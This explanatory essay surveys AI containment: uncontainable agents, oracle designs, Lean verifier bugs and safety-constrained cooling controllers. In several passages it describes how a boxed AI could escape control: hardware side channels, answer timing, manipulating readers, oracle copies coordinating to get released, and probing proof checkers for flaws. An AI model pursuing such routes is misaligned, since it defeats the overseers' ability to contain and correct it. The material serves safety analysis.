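# Keeping AI Deployment Environments Closed: What Withholding Tools, Networks, Other Agents and People Can Achieve

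## What a closed environment is and what would open it

In AI safety, a closed environment is a setting in which people can list or bound everything an AI system could do, both in advance and while it runs. Several proposals for handling very capable systems depend on building such environments. The operators deny the system the tools, network connections and contact with other agents and people that would let it find new things to do, and hope that the remaining set of possible actions is small enough to understand. It is hard to tell how large that remaining set is.

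Chess on paper consists of a board, thirty-two pieces and some rules, which give White exactly twenty legal first moves. Chess across a table also involves a room, an opponent and an audience. In *real is rich*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, lists ways a player there might win besides moving pieces: annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, rearrange the board while he looks away, pay the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. The player could even make badly designed circuits act as a radio and reach the internet through it.

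In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky calls the paper version "logical chess". Its universe contains only the board and two players, and its rules are as unbreakable as physical laws. The question for AI safety is whether anyone can build a real setting that behaves like the logical one. An agent's option space is everything it could do, including what its designers have not thought of. In such a setting, that space would be enumerable, meaning that people could list the options or at least bound their effects.

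### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

The table has what Yudkowsky calls richness, and the paper lacks it. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, when it meets two conditions. Its strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search out the best ones, and people don't know enough about how it works to easily rule out an event or declare a goal unreachable. Logical chess is hard to play well, but it is not rich. It meets the first condition because nobody can work through the whole game, but it fails the second because anyone can say that a bishop will never move to a square of the other colour and that the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw.

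He also sketches a spectrum that runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, and then to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because of the opponent, even though a child can master tic-tac-toe and Go has more positions than the observable universe has atoms. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an overview on a wiki that hosted much of this early writing, points out that a human player may be open to bribery or distraction. The overview adds that a large domain is rich only if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. If a vast space has one unreachable best solution and all the others are equally poor, a superhuman searcher can do little better than a person.

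In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, so that it can find options they neither imagine nor know how to search for. Whether this happens depends on the domain, and a rich domain can make an agent uncontainable. A novice cannot predict a strong chess program's next move, so the program is uncontainable on the board, but it is easily containable off the board because the novice knows it will not tip over the table. Superior intelligence is the usual cause, but a less intelligent system can also surprise people by searching an unfamiliar part of a rich domain.

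An agent's advantage can also take a strong form, in which it has options that people would not recognise even if they saw them. An eleventh-century householder shown the drawing of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool his house, because he does not know the physics that makes it work.

The operators of a closed environment can accept not knowing what the system will do next, as long as they are right about what it cannot do.

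Yudkowsky thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, or could be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are entangled with many others. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, for example, though this doesn't give an agent a way to steer the Moon, since it could not isolate an effect to control. To make "almost all" definite, he proposes in *real is rich* that people should assign at least a one-in-three probability of uncontainability to any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than reporting what the standard axioms of set theory can prove. The page is an unfinished draft, and he stipulates the one-in-three figure to define the claim rather than deriving it from measurement or calculation.

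The companion page *strong uncontainability* collects several reasons for and against believing that we can bound what an agent could do. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry so precisely, and know so well where they come from, that they can be confident no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is not as well mapped, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. History also counts against confidence, because people in the tenth century could not have bounded what people in the twentieth would do. On this evidence, a bound is easiest to believe where the physics is well known and the agent has no contact with people.

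### Open-endedness

Richness describes a domain. A closed environment also has to stay closed while the agent runs, so we need a way to describe a process that keeps producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define such a process formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They work at Google DeepMind and want to build open-ended systems, so they did not design their definition to make such systems look alarming.

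In their set-up a system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which might be aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts uses a statistical model to predict a later one, $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction turns out to be. The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

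In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact, and a still later one exists that the observer would predict even worse on average. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An observer can better predict any given artifact after seeing more of its predecessors. A system is open-ended to that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable.

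Television static shows why one condition is not enough. Once a viewer has learned the distribution of the noise, nothing new remains, because the leftover uncertainty is pure chance and averages out. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, there is always novelty, but the viewer learns nothing because the earlier kinds of noise don't help predict the next.

Both conditions mention an observer, so whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge finds nothing new in them. The time span matters too. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month. The novelty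 then began to level off because the tasks and the agent's neural network were both limited, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended, with that period as its horizon. Likewise, a simulation certified as closed because it held no surprises for researchers who tested it for a week may hold some for a better searcher that spends a year in it.

Some novelty is harmless, and some cannot be described in the terms people used for the environment. Taylor (2018), who studies artificial evolution, distinguishes three kinds of novelty in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*. Exploratory novelty fits the observer's existing model, like a simulated creature with longer limbs. Expansive novelty requires a changed model built from familiar concepts. Transformational novelty requires a new concept, such as flight among creatures that had only walked. Exploratory novelty can continue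 for longer than the universe will last inside a fixed, finite space if the space is large enough. A closed system can therefore still be complex, a distinction that *Causality in the human niche* (2025) also draws.

In these terms, a new chess position is exploratory and a bribe is transformational. The designers of a closed environment want to exclude the bribe, but a list they write in the vocabulary of chess will not include it. Taylor warns that even naming all the relevant variables can be a problem for elaborate systems.

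### The withholding argument

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model the data. To make it open-ended, they suggest giving it search engines, simulated environments, calculators, code interpreters and other agents to interact with, and treating the internet as an ever-growing supply of tasks. Someone who wants to prevent open-endedness can use the same list to decide what to withhold. The argument for doing so has four steps.

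1. An agent's new options come from sources that people can identify: free-form actions, tools, a network, other agents and people.
2. People can remove those sources and keep them out.
3. What remains is an option space that people can list, or whose effects they can bound.
4. People can therefore foresee the hazards before they run the system.

Failed attempts to produce endless novelty give some support for this. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) reports that algorithms built to seek novelty stop producing anything interesting within days, because their domains contain so little. A maze has only so many places to go, and a robot has only so many sensible ways to walk. Nature keeps producing novelty because its solutions create new problems. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of survival, and they made giraffes possible. On this account, removing other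 organisms from an environment removes much of its supply of novelty. This evidence applies only indirectly to AI deployment. The algorithms were weak searchers by the standards of current AI, and they ran out of behaviour that human observers found interesting, which may not include every unintended way to score well.

A cleaner result comes from Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They object that an agent could keep generating novel and learnable behaviour, as Hughes and colleagues define it, without getting better at anything. Their own definition starts from how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one action from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives a reward that depends on an unknown parameter $\theta$. The "bit-equivalent" of an expected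 reward $\rho$ is

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\geq\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A),$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the mean reward of the chosen action $A$ and $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ is the information that the choice carries about $\theta$. It is the least an agent has to know in order to do that well. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

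This cannot happen with a finite set of actions. Selecting one action never takes more than $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ of information, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds that limit. For a panel of 64 buttons, the limit is six bits, however long the agent runs.

Having infinitely many actions is not enough to make an environment open-ended either. If the actions' mean rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time. In Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example, the agent can combine any finite number of components, each with its own unknown value, so there is always another component worth learning about. Being able to combine components freely seems to matter more than the number of actions, and text and program code are both made this way.

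The theorem gives only limited support to the third step of the withholding argument. In a bandit, pressing one button does not change what the next press will do. In most environments it does, so the options include sequences of presses. Ten presses on the 64-button panel allow more than a billion billion sequences. Someone could still bound the panel's effects, but only by understanding the machine behind the buttons, because there are too many sequences to check one by one.

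*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that continual novelty makes it hard to enumerate failures in advance, and that a system whose outputs pass an assessment today may produce unacceptable ones later. Its recommendations include limiting real-world actions and using sandboxes, computing environments built to contain a program's effects, while methods of oversight mature. This is a more modest claim than that a sandbox could hold a superintelligence indefinitely. On that larger claim, *strong uncontainability* leaves open whether any restriction of channels could make the remaining options "too small and flat" to contain anything interesting, and whether the highest reasonable confidence in a sandbox without rich outputs is nearer 20% or 80%.

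The main objections challenge different premises of the argument. Side channels are paths for information or influence that the designers did not intend as inputs or outputs. They count against the premise that people can identify every source. Simulator exploits are strategies that succeed through an error or unintended feature of a simulated environment. They count against the premise that the remainder is small enough to list or bound, because the extra options are inside the environment.

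Other agents and people may be hard to remove completely. A developer who runs many copies of a model at once may reintroduce other agents unintentionally, and an answer is useless if no person ever reads it. Economic pressure also makes it harder to keep them out, because it gives operators a reason to reconnect what they were able to withhold.

### Three meanings of "closed"

A "closed" environment can mean one where people have listed the possible actions, one where they have bounded the effects, or one whose boundary holds in practice. All three are true of logical chess, but much confusion comes from assuming that they also occur together in other environments.

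An agent that can only open or shut a sluice gate has a very short list of actions, but the effects of opening the gate depend on the river, the season and who lives downstream. Bounding those effects requires studying the valley.

An agent's effects can also be bounded when its options cannot be listed. Imagine a prisoner with unlimited paper whose guard burns every page unread. No one could list what the prisoner might write, yet none of the writing affects anything outside the cell. Against a strongly uncontainable agent, such a bound is more useful than a list because no one has to imagine the agent's options or recognise a clever one on sight. But it can also remove much of the agent's usefulness, just as burning the pages prevents anyone from learning from them.

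Whether the boundary holds depends on the guard and the walls. A list of actions or a bound on effects may be correct for the environment as designed, while the environment as built has a gap. Inspection and testing provide evidence, but a test that finds no gap shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had, and the agent may search longer or better. The boundary also has to hold for as long as the agent runs, and a complete list of actions becomes out of date once someone connects a new tool.

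## An oracle allowed only a few bits of output

The tightest closed environment in the AI safety literature leaves an AI with a single bit of output. Such an AI is a kind of oracle, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Yudkowsky arrives at this design through a dialogue between two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks a system that only answers questions is plainly safer than one that acts. Bob keeps finding things the system could still do, and each time Alice restricts it further.

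Bob first objects that if the builders get the system's goals wrong, it may pursue something other than answering questions, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to specify precisely. Alice therefore looks for a confinement that would hold even if the goals were wrong. She proposes putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for the answers. Bob objects that the radio waves depend on currents in the computer's own transistors. She then proposes running the AI inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about the hardware underneath. Bob replies that it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers, and that even if she never mentions humans, it may deduce a great deal from its own code.

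Alice limits the oracle's answer to a few bits. Bob points out that the timing of the answer also carries information. If a one-bit answer can arrive in any of a thousand seconds, the choice of second can carry about ten more bits, so Alice fixes the delivery time.

A few bits of output leave an oracle almost no channel, but as with the sluice gate, a short list of actions can still have large effects. Alice would like to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world past the danger from AI. People would act on the answer without being able to check it. An AI with bad goals could name the policy that favours some later hostile AI, and Bob believes the two AIs could coordinate without exchanging a message.

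Alice's last design is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance. The AI writes a proof, which goes straight to a verifier, a simple program that checks each step and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody reads anything the AI wrote. Bob agrees that the complete system might work but says it is useless.

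The verifier matters more than the small size of the output. A dishonest AI could have given either answer to the policy question. Here it can get a 1 only by supplying a valid proof, so if the verifier is sound, it cannot make a false theorem look true. It can still withhold a proof it knows, because a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived. For each theorem, the AI therefore has only two options that affect the outside world, and people can work out the consequences of both.

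### Oracles with longer answers

Most proposals for oracles allow much more than one bit. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a program confined to a specific physical machine, with a controlled channel for questions and answers and operators who can reset it. They also saw a case for domain-limited oracles, which would be expert in some technical field but poor at other things, such as persuasion. Such an oracle could still be valuable and would have fewer ways to do harm. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

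Armstrong later worked out two designs in more detail in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Both are meant to control what the oracle gains by answering, as well as what it can say.

The counterfactual oracle deals with predictions that change what they predict. Every so often a device erases the answer before anyone sees it. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, according to how well the unread answer matched what happened. In symbols,

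$$R = \mathbb{1}_E \cdot S(o,x),$$

where $\mathbb{1}_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise, and $S(o,x)$ scores the answer $o$ against the outcome $x$. Since an answer that people read earns nothing, the oracle has no reason to choose words that would influence them.

In a small experiment, a simple neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its ordinary profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. For example, a company with an ordinary profit of 6 made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5 for that company, because publishing that number would make it come true. The counterfactual oracle learned the ordinary profits instead. Its error fell to zero when the device erased its answers but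 stayed above zero when people read them.

That remaining error is a drawback of the design, because users learn what would have happened had they not asked. This is useful for a warning, which should lead people to prevent the event, but it may give the wrong number for a sales forecast that the whole market will read. Erasures also deprive users of some answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

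The counterfactual oracle has too many possible answers to list. Its answers can be long, and people read most of them. Its safety depends on the system caring about the reward as its designers wrote it, which is the assumption Bob challenged at the start of the dialogue.

A low-bandwidth oracle is closer to Alice's approach. It can choose its answers only from a list that people wrote and believe contains nothing that could lead to its release. At the extreme, the list is "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, but they would be guessing what a much better persuader than themselves could do.

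The reward depends on what happens after the answer. If the list contains stocks and the question is which will do best over the next week, the reward could be

$$R(o) = \frac{|L|-r(o)}{|L|-1},$$

where $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen stock at the end of the week. The best stock earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The judgement can also be subjective. To ask which research project is most likely to succeed, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle by how much better they think its choice turned out.

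People read every answer from this oracle, so its predictions can again be self-fulfilling. If it recommends a stock, for example, investors may bid up the price. Armstrong's paper therefore recommends questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

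### How short answers add up

Suppose the list has 1,000 entries. One answer carries $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, and a careful team could consider all 1,000 entries one by one. If the team asks 100 questions, the number of possible answer sequences is

$$1000^{100} = 10^{300}.$$

Nobody can review that many. The total is still only about 997 bits, enough for roughly 125 characters of plain text, or one longish sentence. Whether a sentence can be dangerous depends on who reads it and how much the writer knows about them. Even if the sequence doesn't spell anything, a hundred choices of which project to fund could steer a whole research field without any one of them looking odd.

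Users can get around a limit on output by asking many questions. Someone who wants a forbidden program can ask a yes-or-no oracle whether the program's first bit is a 1, then ask about the second, and continue to the end. Limiting the length of each answer doesn't prevent this unless the questions are limited too.

The low-bandwidth design relies on episodic reward to keep the answers separate. The oracle's reward for an answer depends only on events up to the end of that episode, so using one answer to prepare for the next earns it no extra reward. If the reward were summed over all 100 questions, the oracle could earn more by giving a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. People can inspect the list, but this cannot confirm that training has produced a system that disregards later questions.

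Operators can add protection by resetting the oracle after each answer and fixing all the questions beforehand, so that no answer affects what they ask next. A reset erases the oracle's memory but doesn't rule out coordination between copies. In an example from Armstrong's paper, people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can judge the halves only together, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message, even though each of its 32 possible outputs is safe alone, and both gain if reading the message leads people to release them.

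The best questions for such an oracle are therefore ones that people can break into parts, checking the answer to each part before asking the next. Mathematics suits this unusually well because a long proof consists of smaller results, each of which a program can verify.

### Is a provability oracle useless?

Bob calls the provability oracle useless because he wants an AI that could protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. She thinks such a machine could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years.

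Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead. But he says that research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, would have gained a week or perhaps a month. Its researchers rarely knew exactly which theorem they needed, and they spent most of their effort working out what to prove. Alice offers to let the machine suggest theorems. Bob replies that this would again let the machine send people much more information, and a framework it proposed for AI might contain a deadly flaw that its readers fail to notice. Building one harmless oracle also would not stop other developers from building something else.

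AI systems have since become very good at mathematics, even without the tools that a closed environment would withhold. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, the model worked only in text, without internet access, external tools or code. Three former medallists had to grade its proofs.

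Grading became harder when the problems came from research. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts' feedback suggested that at least five of the attempts were probably correct. But another attempt, which OpenAI had been confident of, turned out to be wrong. An oracle that writes its proofs in prose needs expert readers, which brings back the human contact that Alice had removed.

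Formal proof replaces much of that reading. Mathematicians now commonly use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean's logical foundation differs from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, but its kernel, the small section of code that checks proofs, has the same role as Alice's verifier. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, it released a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) noted that the files never used "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean.

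On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and that the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents. The single-agent results are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep other agents out of the environment.

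The release also shows how much depends on the checker. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Independent mathematicians had not confirmed most of the claims when the collection appeared.

Alice's example came true a few weeks later. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. He had found it with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. The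 Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

So for now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why, which is nearly what a provability oracle would have given them. That knowledge is very useful. Alpöge also claimed a proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis, and large parts of number theory and some results in computing depend on that version being true, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A single trustworthy 1 from an oracle for the generalised statement would make all those results unconditional.

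These projects gave people manuscripts, summaries of the model's reasoning and millions of lines of code, all of which they can study for new methods, so none ran in anything like Alice's box. A provability oracle that answered OpenAI's 4,000 problems would return 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Its users would learn which statements had proofs but nothing about how to find other proofs. They would also have to supply each exact statement, which excludes questions where the main work is finding the right thing to prove.

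The record shows that formal mathematics is valuable, but Bob had already conceded that. Software offers a better reply to him, because people there often do know which theorem they need, namely that a given program behaves only as its specification allows. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes companies building AI systems to prove such theorems in hours or days where experts need years. They are doing this partly because AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly. A provability oracle could in principle certify a program that people had written, and nobody would need to read the proof. This would help defend against some dangerous uses of AI, though it falls well short of the protection Bob wants. Metz notes that someone must first write the specification, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software.

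### Errors in the checker

The closure depends on a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean has had bugs, and its users guard against them by running versions of the kernel written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

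Lean's developers fixed two soundness errors in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could have used that error to make the kernel accept any theorem, but according to Lean (2026), it did not affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

The second error did affect that procedure. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. The proof was invalid but passed Lean's checks. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. An independent checker called nanoda had a different error, and Kumar showed that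 a single proof could exploit both, as Lean's developers acknowledged.

Independent checkers give less protection against an AI that searches for their flaws than against an honest author's accidental errors. Two programming teams rarely make the same mistake, so a second checker usually catches an accidental error that the first one misses. But an author who is looking for flaws needs only one in each checker, and the two can be different. An AI trained to obtain a 1 has a reason to look for them. In one version of the provability oracle, the designers keep the verifier's exact code secret from the AI, which makes the search harder but doesn't remove the flaws.

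The checks on the Riemann proof used stronger precautions. Two of the checkers had been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, and the reviewers ran the checks on an inert export, a copy without the original, possibly malicious source code. These steps reduce what people have to trust, but they still have to rely on the hardware and on the definition of a correct proof.

The consequences depend on the kind of error. If the verifier accepts a bad proof, people believe a false theorem, which could be serious if the theorem is that some program is safe. If the proof can take control of the machine that checks it, the AI has gained an action that was not on the list. Destroying the verifier after one use limits how long such a breach could last.

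A sound checker can also certify the wrong statement. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that the claim correctly states the famous problem. For the Riemann Hypothesis, two independent tools matched the theorem to the statement in Mathlib. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reported in October 2026 that the Navier–Stokes proof had passed checkers built by members of the community, but that mathematicians still disputed whether it answered the original question. In Alice's design, people choose the statement, so the AI cannot substitute an easier theorem, but people can still write the statement down wrongly.

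### Scientist AI

The best-known current proposal based on the oracle does not limit output to a few bits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The designers would try to build it without goals of its own. Like the counterfactual oracle, it would be safe because it has no motive to influence people, rather than because it has too few bits to do so.

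The Scientist AI would also be much more useful than a provability oracle, because scientists could ask it about experiments and diseases as well as theorems. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a system's proposed action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold.

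One objection is that a good enough predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The predictor needs no goals of its own, because the person supplies them. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse the system this way. They reply that the system's own harm estimates can screen the actions of any agent built on it, and that technical safeguards would need support from laws and institutions.

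That reply works only if the person building the agent keeps the guardrail switched on and the estimates are good. A provability oracle's answer comes with a proof that a small program can check, but no comparable program can check an estimate that some action in the world has a 2% chance of causing serious harm.

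## A cooling plant controller with a fixed list of settings

In a cooling plant, unlike in most of the physical world, a simple program can check much of what an AI proposes. The AI proposes numbers, such as a water temperature or a number of pumps, and the program compares them with limits that engineers have set. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have built such controllers, which are the best working example of the withholding strategy because they save energy without tools, conversation or free-form actions.

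Many large buildings and data centres use chilled water for cooling. Machines called chillers cool the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Fixed rules usually determine which machines run and the setpoint, or target value, for each. The best combination changes with the weather and the amount of heat in the building, and simple rules only approximate it.

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to data-centre operators. The operators learned some new practices from it but found that its recommendations took too much work to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that applies the settings itself. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues then adapted the method to commercial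 buildings, working with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems. Their controller uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from experience which actions earn the most reward, and it earns more reward the less energy the plant uses.

### One control cycle

Both controllers choose new settings every five minutes. The one for commercial buildings starts by reading 50 values, including temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine is on. The engineers picked these from 176 available measurements.

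The controller has twelve settings, each with a fixed range. At one site it could set a chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), run one to three cooling towers, and choose a flow of 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute through the pumps that carry heat away from the chillers. Even with four positions for each continuous setting, there are about ten million combinations. The engineers wrote 59 constraints on the settings, and about 100,000 combinations usually satisfy them.

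Ten small neural networks then predict what each remaining combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the energy use and 24 readings that have limits, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. For a reading with an upper limit $u$, the controller keeps a combination only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \leq u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ measures how much they disagree, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the controller is. Luo and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. If the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.5°F with a spread of 0.7°F, the controller discards the combination, because the sum is 45.2°F.

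From the remaining combinations, the controller usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. About 5% of the time, it tries a promising combination whose predicted energy use is less certain, to learn from the result. It retrains every day on the new data.

The building's own management system checks the chosen settings and can change them before they reach the machines. Similarly, in Google's data centres, the AI runs in the cloud and a local control system checks its instructions against a separate set of limits.

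The fixed rules run the commercial plant by default, and the AI takes over only when an operator flips a switch. Control returns to the rules automatically if a reading breaks its limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no combination passes all the checks. The developers or the building-management company can also stop the AI, and the company must then flip the switch again to restart it. In Google's data centres, operators can leave AI control at any time, and the handover is gradual to avoid sudden changes to the machines.

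### What the controllers saved

Google's autonomous system improved cooling efficiency by about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured this as energy used per unit of cooling, compared with the data centres' performance before AI control. This comparison cannot fully separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) explained that the better-known 40% figure comes from the earlier system, whose recommendations people carried out. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites that result, although reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

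The tests in commercial buildings had a better design. Luo and colleagues ran one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each lasted three months, with the AI and the fixed rules controlling the plant on alternate days. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had already tuned the fixed rules for the project, so the savings over an ordinary plant might have been larger.

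Both tests ran in a season of changing weather, and the AI saved less when it was hot and the machines were near full capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, though Luo and colleagues say the core algorithm there is similar to theirs.

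Companies have continued to develop specialised controllers. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a controller in a simulator because a policy learned on the live plant could let temperatures become unsafe. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control systems, reported that its agent reduced temperature overshoots in liquid-cooled AI data centres by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. This self-reported figure measures stability, so it cannot be compared with the energy savings. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a joint trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

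The restrictions reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao deliberately gave their system a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and they planned to widen it as the technology matured. In the commercial buildings, the engineers several times found that the fixed rules were using settings the AI would have chosen but was not allowed to, and then relaxed the limits.

### Limiting effects without listing plans

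Sequences of settings multiply in the same way as an oracle's short answers. Suppose a small illustrative plant has eight controls with five positions each, and an AI chooses all eight once an hour for a day. The number of joint settings, and the number of ways to choose them 24 times, are

$$5^8 = 390{,}625 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 390{,}625^{24} = 5^{192} \approx 10^{134}.$$

A computer can check 390,625 settings easily, but nothing could check $10^{134}$ sequences.

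The engineers can still limit what all those sequences do. Suppose the water must not exceed 10°C, and it warms by at most 0.1°C a minute even with the worst permitted settings and the greatest possible heat load. A local controller takes over if the water reaches 9°C and needs at most ten minutes to stop the rise, so the water can warm by at most one more degree, to 10°C. This holds for every sequence, including any that a hostile and very intelligent agent might choose, as long as the agent cannot disable the local controller.

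The same reasoning works for any number of temperatures and pressures. Let $S$ be the set of safe conditions and $f(s,a,w)$ the condition that follows from condition $s$, settings $a$ and outside influences $w$, such as the weather. The local controller permits only the settings

$$A(s) = \{a : f(s,a,w)\in S \text{ for every } w\in W\},$$

where $W$ contains all the outside influences that the engineers allow for. If the plant starts in $S$ and at least one setting is always permitted, it is still in $S$ after the first step, and therefore after the second, and so on. For this to work, the engineers have to be right about $f$ and $W$, and the description of the plant has to include anything with a delayed effect.

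In the commercial plants, a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off might look safe for the next 15 minutes but leave too little cooling an hour later. Luo and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules, rather than the learned model, to decide how many chillers to run.

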